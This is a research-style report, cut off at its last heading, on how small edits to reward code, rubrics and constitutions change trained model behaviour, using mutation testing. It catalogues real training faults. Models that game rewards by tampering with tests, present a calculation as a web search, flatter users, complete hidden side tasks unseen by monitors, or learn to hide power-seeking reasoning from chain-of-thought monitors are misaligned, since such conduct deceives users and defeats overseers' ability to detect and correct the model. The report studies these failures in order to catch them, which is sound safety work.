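# How sensitive is learned behavior to small edits in a safety specification?

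## Specifications, training and mutation testing

AI developers write a specification, which states how a model should behave, and then use it to train the model. A specification can be a ten-line program, a list of scoring criteria or an essay of many pages. People edit specifications constantly. They fix bugs, reweight criteria, tighten sentences and occasionally get a sign wrong. This report is about how differently a model would behave if it were trained again on the edited version, which can't be determined by reading the edit alone.

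Software engineers have studied a related question since the 1970s. In mutation testing, they introduce faults into a program, one small edit at a time, and check whether any test fails. The same method works on a specification, but with complications, mostly because the process that leads from the text to the trained model is long and noisy.

### How a specification reaches the weights

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large amount of text and then train it further in later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely.

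An edit changes this number most directly when it is made to the reward code, the program that computes the number. For a math problem, the code may compare the final answer with a known one, and for a programming problem, it may run a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives both as standard cases, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Editing one line of the code changes the reward of every answer that the line applies to.

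Many answers are too open-ended for a program to check, and there developers use a rubric, a list of written criteria, often with weights. A grader, usually another language model, decides how well an answer meets each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

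Here x is the prompt, y the answer, c a criterion, w its weight and s the grader's score. *EvoRubrics* (2026) also allows negative weights, for things an answer should avoid, and divides the sum by the highest positive total an answer could reach. Because of that division, editing a positive weight can change the score of an answer that does not meet the edited criterion. For example, if three criteria have weights 3, 2 and −2, an answer that meets only the first and the last scores (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Raising the middle weight from 2 to 5 lowers the same answer's score to 1/8, or about 0.13.

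*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested two ways of grading with a rubric. In the first, the grader gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the arithmetic that combines them can be inspected. In the second, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, so the effect of an edit depends on how the grading model interprets it. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run with separate verdicts, using 402 prompts with about seven criteria each, 50 training steps and roughly $12 in grader fees. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while the model continued to miss some criteria about content and facts. This suggests that a criterion's assigned weight is at best a rough guide to how much it will influence the model.

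The grader can also be a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The written specification here is the instruction sheet for the human raters. Casper and colleagues noted that no public research had yet examined how the framing of those instructions affects the outcome.

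A constitution is a document in ordinary language that describes how a model should act and why. OpenAI's version is the Model Spec. These texts are long. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) counts 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the 2026 revision of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, so a 34-token sentence is about a thousandth of it. Developers have to turn a constitution into training material. When Anthropic announced the new text in January 2026, it listed several kinds: documents that help Claude learn the constitution, conversations with responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses.

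In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on a short constitution of five rules, using documents, then demonstrations, then AI feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote synthetic documents describing the rules in various settings, and the researchers trained the model on these as ordinary text. Document training of this kind is called midtraining when it comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning on example conversations. Next, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which one of the rules applied, and gpt-oss-20b answered them with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers kept the answers that were consistent with the constitution and trained the model on them without the constitution in the prompt, so that it would have to behave that way without seeing the text. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning,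 in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution and set the reward.

Two of the five rules, a preference for six listed cheeses and a pro-American stance, made training effects easier to see because the original model had neither preference. It already partly followed the other three rules, on honesty, harm and gaming evaluations, so training effects on those were harder to see. By the end, the models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company. But lying on a set of factual questions fell after the documents and demonstrations, then returned close to its original rate after the reinforcement learning, even though the judge in that stage used the same constitution.

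Anthropic's own process has more steps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas. The researchers split the constitution into sections, generated scenarios, had Claude draft and improve the prompts, and generated responses. Claude then rewrote each response with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of test dilemmas without this last step, compared with 1% with it. So the wording of a section does matter in this process, but it affects the trained model indirectly, through how another model interprets it.

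Developers describe this connection with different degrees of confidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states in its preface that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". "Directly" overstates the connection, since many drafts lie between a sentence and the weights, and the preface acknowledges that behavior may not always match the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for human readers. It lists reasons why trained models depart from the Model Spec: training lags behind revisions, training can accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, no training covers every situation, and a model can learn the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

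### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning optimizes whatever the reward measures, even where the reward is wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits of the reward or measuring mechanism and uses "specification gaming" for the wider pattern of satisfying an objective as written but not as intended. The idea has been a practical concern in AI safety for a decade, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), and the problem grows as an imperfect measure is optimized harder. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison within one model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.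 This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one pair of models on one benchmark.

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting behavior. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the price. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for it: a model that pursues a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in that reward. It is a blunt tool. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a model changes and has no bearing on the direction. It is also optional. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods drop the penalty to allow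 larger shifts, while other work finds that a well-designed penalty helps both performance and stability.

### Mutation testing on a five-line reward

Suppose a model writes programs. The developer rewards it for passing tests and penalizes it for tampering with the test files:

```python
def reward(passed, total, edited_tests):
    score = passed / total
    if edited_tests:
        score = score - 1.0
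    return max(score, -1.0)
```

An honest attempt scores between 0 and 1. An attempt that edits the tests scores at most 0, so cheating never scores higher than honest work. The developer has two checks on this scoring function. The first requires an honest attempt that passes all ten tests to score exactly 1. The second requires an attempt that passes all ten by editing the tests to score less than 1.

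A mutant is a copy of the specification with one deliberate small edit, and an edit operator is a rule for producing mutants, such as "flip a sign". Here are three mutants, each with a change to a single line:

| Edit operator | New line | Score for tampering, 10 of 10 | Meaning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a sign | `score = score + 1.0` | 2.0 | changed | detected |
| Change a constant | `score = score - 0.5` | 0.5 | changed | survives |
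| Delete a limit | `return score` | 0.0 | preserved | equivalent |

The sign flip is a detected mutant (software engineers say "killed"), because tampering now scores 2 and the developer's check on tampering fails. The halved penalty is a surviving mutant, because tampering scores 0.5, which is still less than 1, so both checks pass. It is still a serious bug, because the model scores higher by tampering on hard tasks, where an honest attempt might pass four tests out of ten and earn 0.4. The deleted limit is an equivalent mutant, which no test could detect, because the score cannot fall below −1 even without the limit.

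The mutation score measures how good the checks are. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) defines it as detected mutants divided by non-equivalent mutants, which gives one out of two here. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) divides by all generated mutants, which gives one out of three. Under that definition, even an excellent set of tests usually scores below 100%. Excluding equivalent mutants is fairer but harder, since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent.

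The surviving mutant matters more than the mutation score because it shows the developer which check is missing. Here, the mutant with the halved penalty shows the need for a check that tampering never scores more than an honest attempt that passes no tests. The original function would pass this check because it gives both attempts 0, while the mutant would fail because it gives tampering 0.5 and the honest attempt 0.

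Mutation testing uses small edits for two reasons. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, described by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. It holds that a program by a competent programmer is either correct or close to a correct one, so the errors worth looking for are small departures from a correct program. The second is the coupling effect, described by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, which is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex errors too. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) finds several rigorous studies supporting the coupling effect but calls the evidence on competent programmers inconclusive. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) adds that mutants are worth a tester's time only if they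 are coupled to real faults.

Budd and colleagues also proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which are programs made of rules that pair conditions with actions. If a set of tests distinguishes a table from every non-equivalent mutant with one altered condition, it also distinguishes that table from every different table with the same conditions and actions. This requires at most two tests per table entry. But the proof assumes that no two rules lead to the same set of actions, and they give an example where this assumption fails and the tests miss the difference between two tables. A constitution seems to violate the assumption, because many of its clauses end in the same action, declining the request. Tests that catch every one-clause edit to such a document may therefore still miss a larger error.

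### Fault injection

Fault injection also introduces defects deliberately, but to study the running system. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) distinguishes mutation testing, which assesses whether a test suite can kill mutants, from fault injection, which studies whether a fault activates, how far it spreads, and whether the system contains or reports it.

In their own experiment, they planted 122 faults, one per run, in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. Each run used the same workload, which included tasks such as starting a virtual machine and attaching a storage volume. They recorded error responses, system logs, which code had run, and whether the resources really worked. The workload reached the faulty code in 116 runs. Of those, 65 produced a visible failure, and the other 51 left no trace in any of the records. Some of the visible failures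 were "silent", meaning that the platform reported success but delivered something unusable. This happened with seven of the 23 faults that a rule-based tool planted in OpenStack's compute service.

Both ideas apply to training. A flipped sign in the tampering penalty stays dormant as long as the model never tampers during training, because the faulty line never runs. A failure is silent when the retrained model's usual evaluation scores look fine but its behavior has changed in ways those evaluations don't measure.

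### From grading tests to measuring behavior

In software, developers use mutants to evaluate a test suite. Once a test fails, the mutant is detected, and how badly it would have behaved doesn't matter. With a specification, researchers need to measure both how far the trained behavior moves and whether the developer's checks detect the change, because behavior can move a long way in an area that no evaluation covers.

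The size of the edit says little about how far behavior will move. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* gives the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y, x)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability π_ref by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward R, and Z rescales the total to one. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.4, and the starting model edits the tests to get full marks 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the original five-line reward reduces tampering to about 0.02%, while the mutant with the halved penalty raises it to 2.7%. With β = 0.02, the same mutant raises it to 60%. These are not forecasts, because real training runs stop short of the optimum, but the same edit produces more than twenty times as much tampering at the lower β.

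OpenAI scores its models on scenarios drawn from the Model Spec and reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It designed the suite to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. A change to one clause would therefore affect few scenarios and barely change the overall percentage. Someone would have to look at the scenarios for that clause to notice the change.

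Panichella and Liem question whether most mutation testing of trained models is really mutation testing. They argue that the training algorithm acts as the programmer and the training data as its test suite, so an experimenter who corrupts the data changes the tests rather than the program. The same objection applies to reward code, which is a program with its own tests but is also the test that the model trains to pass. They recommend stating explicitly which role each part plays. Here, the experimenter edits the specification, keeps the developer's evaluations unchanged, and measures the trained model.

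A second problem is harder to remove by choosing a definition. Training the same model twice on the same data can give noticeably different models, even without an edit. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, who built a mutation tool for reinforcement learning, warn in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) that two people who train agents from the same specification can reach opposite verdicts on the same mutant. Their runs differ only in the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of training. Comparing one run on the original with one run on the mutant therefore shows very little about the effect of the edit.

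### Meaning and behavior

Software mutants stand in for faults, and the equivalent ones are a nuisance. For a specification, edits that keep the meaning are worth making deliberately. A meaning-preserving edit, such as a paraphrase, should leave behavior unchanged. A meaning-changing edit should change behavior in a way that the experimenter states beforehand. That gives four possible results:

| | Behavior stays | Behavior moves |
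|---|---|---|
| **Meaning preserved** | As intended | Failure: behavior depends on the wording |
| **Meaning changed** | Failure: training ignored the change | As intended, if it moves in the stated way |

A rule in Khursheed and colleagues' constitution reads "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause serious harm". Rewriting it as "ChatGPT never assists anybody in causing serious harm" changes over half the words but keeps the same rule. Deleting "serious" extends the rule to minor harm. A model retrained on the paraphrase should behave as before, while one retrained on the version without "serious" should refuse more requests for help with minor harm. If the second model also starts refusing ordinary chemistry questions, its behavior has changed more than the edit justifies.

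Behavior that shifts under a paraphrase is worrying because no reviewer would have flagged the edit. It is also hard to establish, because two careful readers may disagree about whether the paraphrase kept the meaning. Reward code allows a cleaner control. Deleting the useless limit in the five-line function leaves every reward identical, so any difference between the trained models must be background variation.

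If a real change to the specification doesn't change the model's behavior, the developer is left believing in a rule that the model doesn't follow. But behavior can also stay the same for innocent reasons. The model may have behaved that way before training. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests either before or after Khursheed and colleagues trained it, so those requests could not show whether the rule about harm had any effect. Or two clauses may forbid the same thing, so that deleting one leaves the requirement in place and the model should behave as before. That deletion belongs in the top row of the table, and the experimenter can only know this by reading the whole specification before training to see what it still requires without the clause.

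## Choosing edits that resemble real mistakes

A software engineer can test thousands of mutants overnight because each needs only a quick run of the test suite. A mutant of a specification needs at least one training run, and really several, because results vary by seed. A study can therefore test only about a dozen edits, perhaps fewer at the scale of a commercial model. If those edits were random, most would be wasted. Changing an arbitrary character in reward code often crashes the program, and changing an arbitrary letter in a constitution produces a typo that wouldn't stop any reader from understanding the text. Faults that developers have really made are a better source of edits, because competent people missed them and they reached a training run.

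Some evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) took their edit operators from faults that developers had reported online, and compared the resulting mutants with those of the older tool by Tambon and colleagues. They reasoned that a useful set of mutants should separate strong tests from weak ones. Their weak tests used starting situations that the trained agent handled comfortably, while their strong tests used situations in which they expected the mutant to fail. On a simulated moon landing, with agents trained using the common algorithm PPO, the strong tests detected 73% of the new mutants on average and the weak tests 8%. Both sets of tests detected 83% of the older tool's mutants, so those mutants were of little use for separating strong tests from weak ones. The new mutants' advantage was much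 smaller on an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart.

Realism may not fully explain the result. The older tool also took some of its operators from real faults, and for each operator, Thomas and colleagues kept the mutant closest to the original setting, provided that it was detectable and not obviously broken. Their result therefore supports choosing small edits at least as much as realistic ones. An experimenter can do both by taking the kind of fault from a real case and trying it at several sizes.

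### A sign flipped during a refactor

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a well-known reward bug. The OpenAI team was training a model to continue text in a positive tone, using a reward model learned from human ratings. Someone refactored the code, which was supposed to reorganize it without changing what it did, but the edit flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

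Two flips sound worse than one, but here the second undid part of the first. Write r for the reward model's score and β × KL for the penalty. The published description fits an arrangement in which the first flip applied to the whole training reward and the second to the penalty inside it:

| Version | What training maximizes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | r − β × KL | positive, natural text |
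| Whole reward flipped | −r + β × KL | gibberish |
| Whole reward and penalty flipped | −r − β × KL | natural text that raters would hate |

The first flip alone would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language, and anyone reading a sample would have noticed the problem. With both flips, the penalty still kept the model close to ordinary English, but the reward pushed it toward whatever raters scored lowest. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening was.

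The bug lasted for one training run, and the researchers, who were asleep during the run, found the problem after it finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, so that a rater who saw the output could stop the training.

Reproducing this fault requires flipping the sign of only the reward model's score and leaving the penalty unchanged. This one-character edit gives the objective in the last row of the table. Flipping the whole training reward instead gives a mutant that even the crudest check would detect. The first mutant is more informative because its output is fluent, so a developer who looked only for broken text would miss it.

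### An instruction nobody wrote

In a second, much less discussed case from the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, and the trained models mostly copied. This training raised the share of news summaries that began with the article's first three words from 10.4% to 77.6%. For Reddit posts, the share rose from 1.3% to 28.3%.

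Sentences copied from an article are usually true, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate after training, compared with 6 of 30 before. They offered two explanations for the copying. It may have been the easiest way to be accurate, which the instructions asked for. Or raters who wanted to work fast may have checked mainly for copying, because it is easy to verify. Only the second explains why raters strongly preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people. The researchers said they had failed to detect and penalize copying during data collection.

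The fault here is one missing sentence, though nobody deleted it. No one then added the sentence, collected new ratings and retrained, so the missing instruction may have mattered less than the raters' habits. Of the published incidents, this is still the closest to the operator "drop a clause". An experimenter could run it in either direction, by deleting an existing prohibition or adding a new one.

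### New rewards with side effects

In later cases, the developers usually meant to change the model's behavior but got a different change from the one they wanted. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. That May, it published an explanation listing several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

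Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback gets a fifth of the weight, the flattering answer now scores higher, with 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 against 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 for the honest one. The main reward's code has not changed, so a reviewer who checked only that code would find nothing wrong. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so the size of the real edit is unknown.

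OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Users noticed the sycophancy within days. Because several changes went out together, we can't tell from this case how much the feedback reward contributed. An experiment that changed one weight at a time could measure its contribution.

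GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do a calculation and presented this to the user as a web search. OpenAI's researchers called this "calculator hacking", and in a post that December they traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The reward may have counted calls to the tool without checking whether they found anything, but OpenAI has not published the code, so any account of the bug's form or size is a guess. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior that the company tracked across the GPT-5 models.

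The habit also persisted in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in real ChatGPT traffic at 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. They had forecast 1.7 for GPT-5.4 by having it answer old conversations. They attributed most of the error to differences between the setup that generated those answers and the one that serves real users. In a retrospective test, they also found that an automated audit of such simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release, though the behavior was fairly common and they already knew about it.

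None of these publications explains why the habit persisted. The bug may have survived into later training runs, or later models may have learned the habit from earlier models' outputs. The difference matters to an experimenter because, in the second case, fixing the reward code would not be enough to remove the behavior.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest account of a reward that favored the wrong thing. OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage the style of "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. The signal unintentionally tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. This was true in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited. That figure shows how consistent the bias was, but OpenAI did not publish how much the words raised the score. Even a small bonus can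 have a large effect if training applies it often enough.

In production, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it. Part of the gap comes from the Nerdy prompt, which included an instruction to use playful language and would have produced some whimsy even without any special reward.

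The other third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, so it tracked how often the creature words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one condition to the other, and that later training could have strengthened it. In its account, some rewarded answers contained the words, the model then used them more often, and some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Its investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

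This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would settle the question. Its later changes don't separate the causes either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality but still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

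The fault took months to find, and no evaluation score had fallen or training metric jumped. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look alarming at the time. The investigation resumed only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't, and the Nerdy reward stood out at once.

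To copy this fault, the experimenter picks a harmless feature that sometimes accompanies the desired style, adds a small bonus for it that applies only under a set condition, and measures how often the feature appears where the bonus never applied. OpenAI's reward had kept its condition, so applying the bonus everywhere would copy a different fault, a lost condition in the reward code. Running both versions would show how much of the feature's spread happens even when the condition works.

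### Reward code that could read the reasoning

Recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have other models read it, to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. For this to work, the reward should not depend on the reasoning. Otherwise, a model can get a higher reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts while behaving just as before. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally let graders see the reasoning.

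Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed chains of thought to reward code in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases this code included reward models. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed during their training. A fault like this can be a tiny change in the code, perhaps one extra field in the text that a grader receives, while the written criteria stay the same.

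Anthropic does not know what the exposure did, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one of its tests, a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, which could explain the rise without the exposure.

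Anthropic had made this kind of error before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a separate fault in the training of Opus 4.6 that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Redwood thought a few hours of inspection could have revealed the larger leak, but that the smaller one would have been harder to spot. One of its researchers guessed that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that these accidents were not the main reason.

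OpenAI found its own leak by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of exposure. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer safety-relevant facts about a model's behavior from its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* goes through the evidence, which OpenAI had shared before publication. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected. This rerun is the closest any of these incidents came to a mutation experiment, but OpenAI did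 not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by news of the leak. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too specific for the measurements to detect. OpenAI had compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that didn't, and the two agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. If that second pair disagreed 3% of the time, a 1% effect from the reasoning would go undetected.

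The review gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same. This would involve only about 15 attempts in a million (the reviewer gives a share ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetic slip), but in a training run as large as OpenAI's, that might still be enough to change the model's behavior. The reviewer put the chance that the leak had suppressed reasoning of this kind at around 3%.

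OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately rewarded properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. All but one exposed more samples than any of the affected models had seen, and that much training didn't change the properties. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but argued that a rare admission might disappear faster than a general tone.

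OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is consistent with a small effect or none. Across 13 evaluations, the model's reasoning was slightly easier to monitor than GPT-5.2 Thinking's and somewhat harder than GPT-5 Thinking's. Monitorability fell substantially in two groups of tests. OpenAI read samples and attributed much of the fall to flawed grading in the tests. That may well be right, but the interpretation of the two worst results then depends on the developer's reading of its own transcripts. Comparing released models also can't isolate the leak's effect, because much else changed between them.

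### Faults from forums and repositories

These incidents come from two companies. Thomas and colleagues looked for faults among a much larger group, people who use ready-made reinforcement learning software for their own projects. They collected 1,120 bug reports, code changes and similar items from GitHub, and 1,667 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Two people labeled each item. Their agreement was poor at first (0.546, where 1 is perfect) but rose to 0.926 after they met to discuss their differences. The final taxonomy has 48 types of fault, and one of its main branches is the reward function.

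Four types in that branch concern how the developer defines the reward:

- The function is a poor measure of the goal, often because it combines several terms and the developer has to set their weights by hand. A walking robot, for instance, might earn reward for speed and lose it for vibration and energy use.
- The reward is too sparse, for example because it comes only at the end of an episode, and the agent gets too little information to learn from.
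- The function doesn't cover everything that the agent might do. The five-line reward for programming tasks has this fault, since it divides by the number of tests and would crash on a task that has none.
- The developer adds a bonus for progress and forgets to set it to zero at the end.

The last type needs some explanation. Developers often speed up learning by giving each state a "potential", a number for how promising it looks, and paying the agent for the change in potential at each step. Over a whole episode, the intermediate values cancel:

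total bonus = potential at the end − potential at the start

Without discounting, every episode from the same start gets the same total bonus if the final potential is always zero, so the bonus can't change which behavior is best. If the developer omits the one assignment that sets the final potential to zero, an episode that ends in a state with potential 5 earns 5 more bonus points than one that ends in a state with potential 0. The agent may then prefer to end in a promising state instead of finishing the task, even though the bonus was meant to preserve the goal.

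Three more types concern scale. Developers leave out a rescaling that the training algorithm needs, add a harmful one, or rescale the reward in the wrong order relative to the agent's other inputs. The last type is a badly chosen discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so that later rewards count for less. Even a small reduction in γ, from 0.99 to 0.9, cuts the weight of a reward 100 steps away from about 0.37 to about 0.00003.

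Thomas and colleagues derived three operators from this branch: change the discount factor, make the reward sparse, and change its scale. They implemented only the first. Making a reward sparse requires knowing how a particular reward function works, so they considered such operators too specific for a general tool and left them out. An experimenter who edits one known specification can still make this change. In the five-line reward, it would mean replacing the fraction of tests passed with 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything else.

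The branch contains no sign flips, leaked inputs or unwanted correlates. This is partly because the researchers set aside generic coding errors when they compared their taxonomy with an earlier one, and a stray minus sign may count as generic. It is also because people have more reason to ask for help online when their agent fails to learn than when it learns the wrong thing very well.

### The faults nobody noticed

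Every published bug is one that somebody noticed, so this record is biased toward faults with visible effects. Explicit text, extravagant flattery and mentions of goblins are all easy to spot. A reward that made a model slightly less likely to express uncertainty might never have led to an investigation. Published bugs therefore probably have larger effects, on average, than reward bugs in general.

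The chain-of-thought leaks show that training mistakes can go unnoticed. OpenAI found its leak by scanning records of past training, and nothing in the models' behavior had revealed it. Shortly before OpenAI disclosed the leak, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its reward away from the reasoning. Without a published bug, outsiders could not tell whether a training process was clean or had just not been checked yet.

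Bugs that developers catch early are also missing. Anthropic checks its training tasks for exploitable rewards before using them, and reports that it found and fixed numerous problems this way, but doesn't list them. Those problems would be some of the most useful to copy, because they show what developers commonly get wrong rather than what they fail to catch. Companies also choose which mistakes to publish, and most have published none.

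An experimenter can partly correct for this by including edits with no known precedent and by testing known faults at sizes well below those that attracted attention. For example, a leak that affects 0.01% of episodes belongs in the set along with one that affects 8%.

### A list of operators

In most of these faults, each line of the reward did what its author intended. The trouble came from how a new term interacted with the old ones, what the grader could see, or what else the reward unintentionally favored. A tool that only altered characters and constants in reward code would reproduce the 2019 sign flip and could reproduce a change of weights, but it would not reproduce the leaks or the goblins.

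Two of the operators below apply mainly to written rules and have weaker support. "Drop a clause" is based on the summarization case, where the clause never existed. "Swap 'must' and 'should'" has no documented case here, but it is worth including because an editor could easily make the swap for style and change the rule by accident. Technical standards often use "must" for an absolute requirement and "should" for one that allows exceptions, while many writers use the two interchangeably.

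All the operators change the specification's meaning. The sizes are suggestions, except the shares of episodes in the third row, which come from the incidents.

| Fault | Edit operator | Example and size | Real case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign error reverses the goal | Flip a sign | Change `r` to `-r` and keep the KL penalty: one character | Yes: OpenAI, 2019 |
| A new term weakens an old one | Rescale a term | Lower the main reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.8 and give the rest to user feedback | Yes: GPT-4o, 2025, among several changes |
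| The grader sees text that it should not score | Leak an input | Add the chain of thought to the grader's input in 8%, 1.5% or 0.01% of episodes | Yes: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The reward favors something that accompanies the goal | Reward a correlate | Add 0.05 for a creature word, or for any call to the web tool | Yes: the Nerdy personality; probably GPT-5.1 |
| A reward meant for one setting applies in all | Apply a reward outside its condition | Delete one `if` statement | No: the goblins spread although the condition held |
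| The rules omit a requirement | Drop a clause | Delete one sentence or one criterion | Partly: the 2019 rater instructions never had the clause |
| A requirement becomes optional, or the reverse | Swap "must" and "should" | Change one word | No |
| Partial success earns nothing | Make the reward sparse | Replace the fraction of tests passed with pass or fail: one line | Yes, in developers' posts about other kinds of agent |

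## Predicting which reward edits matter

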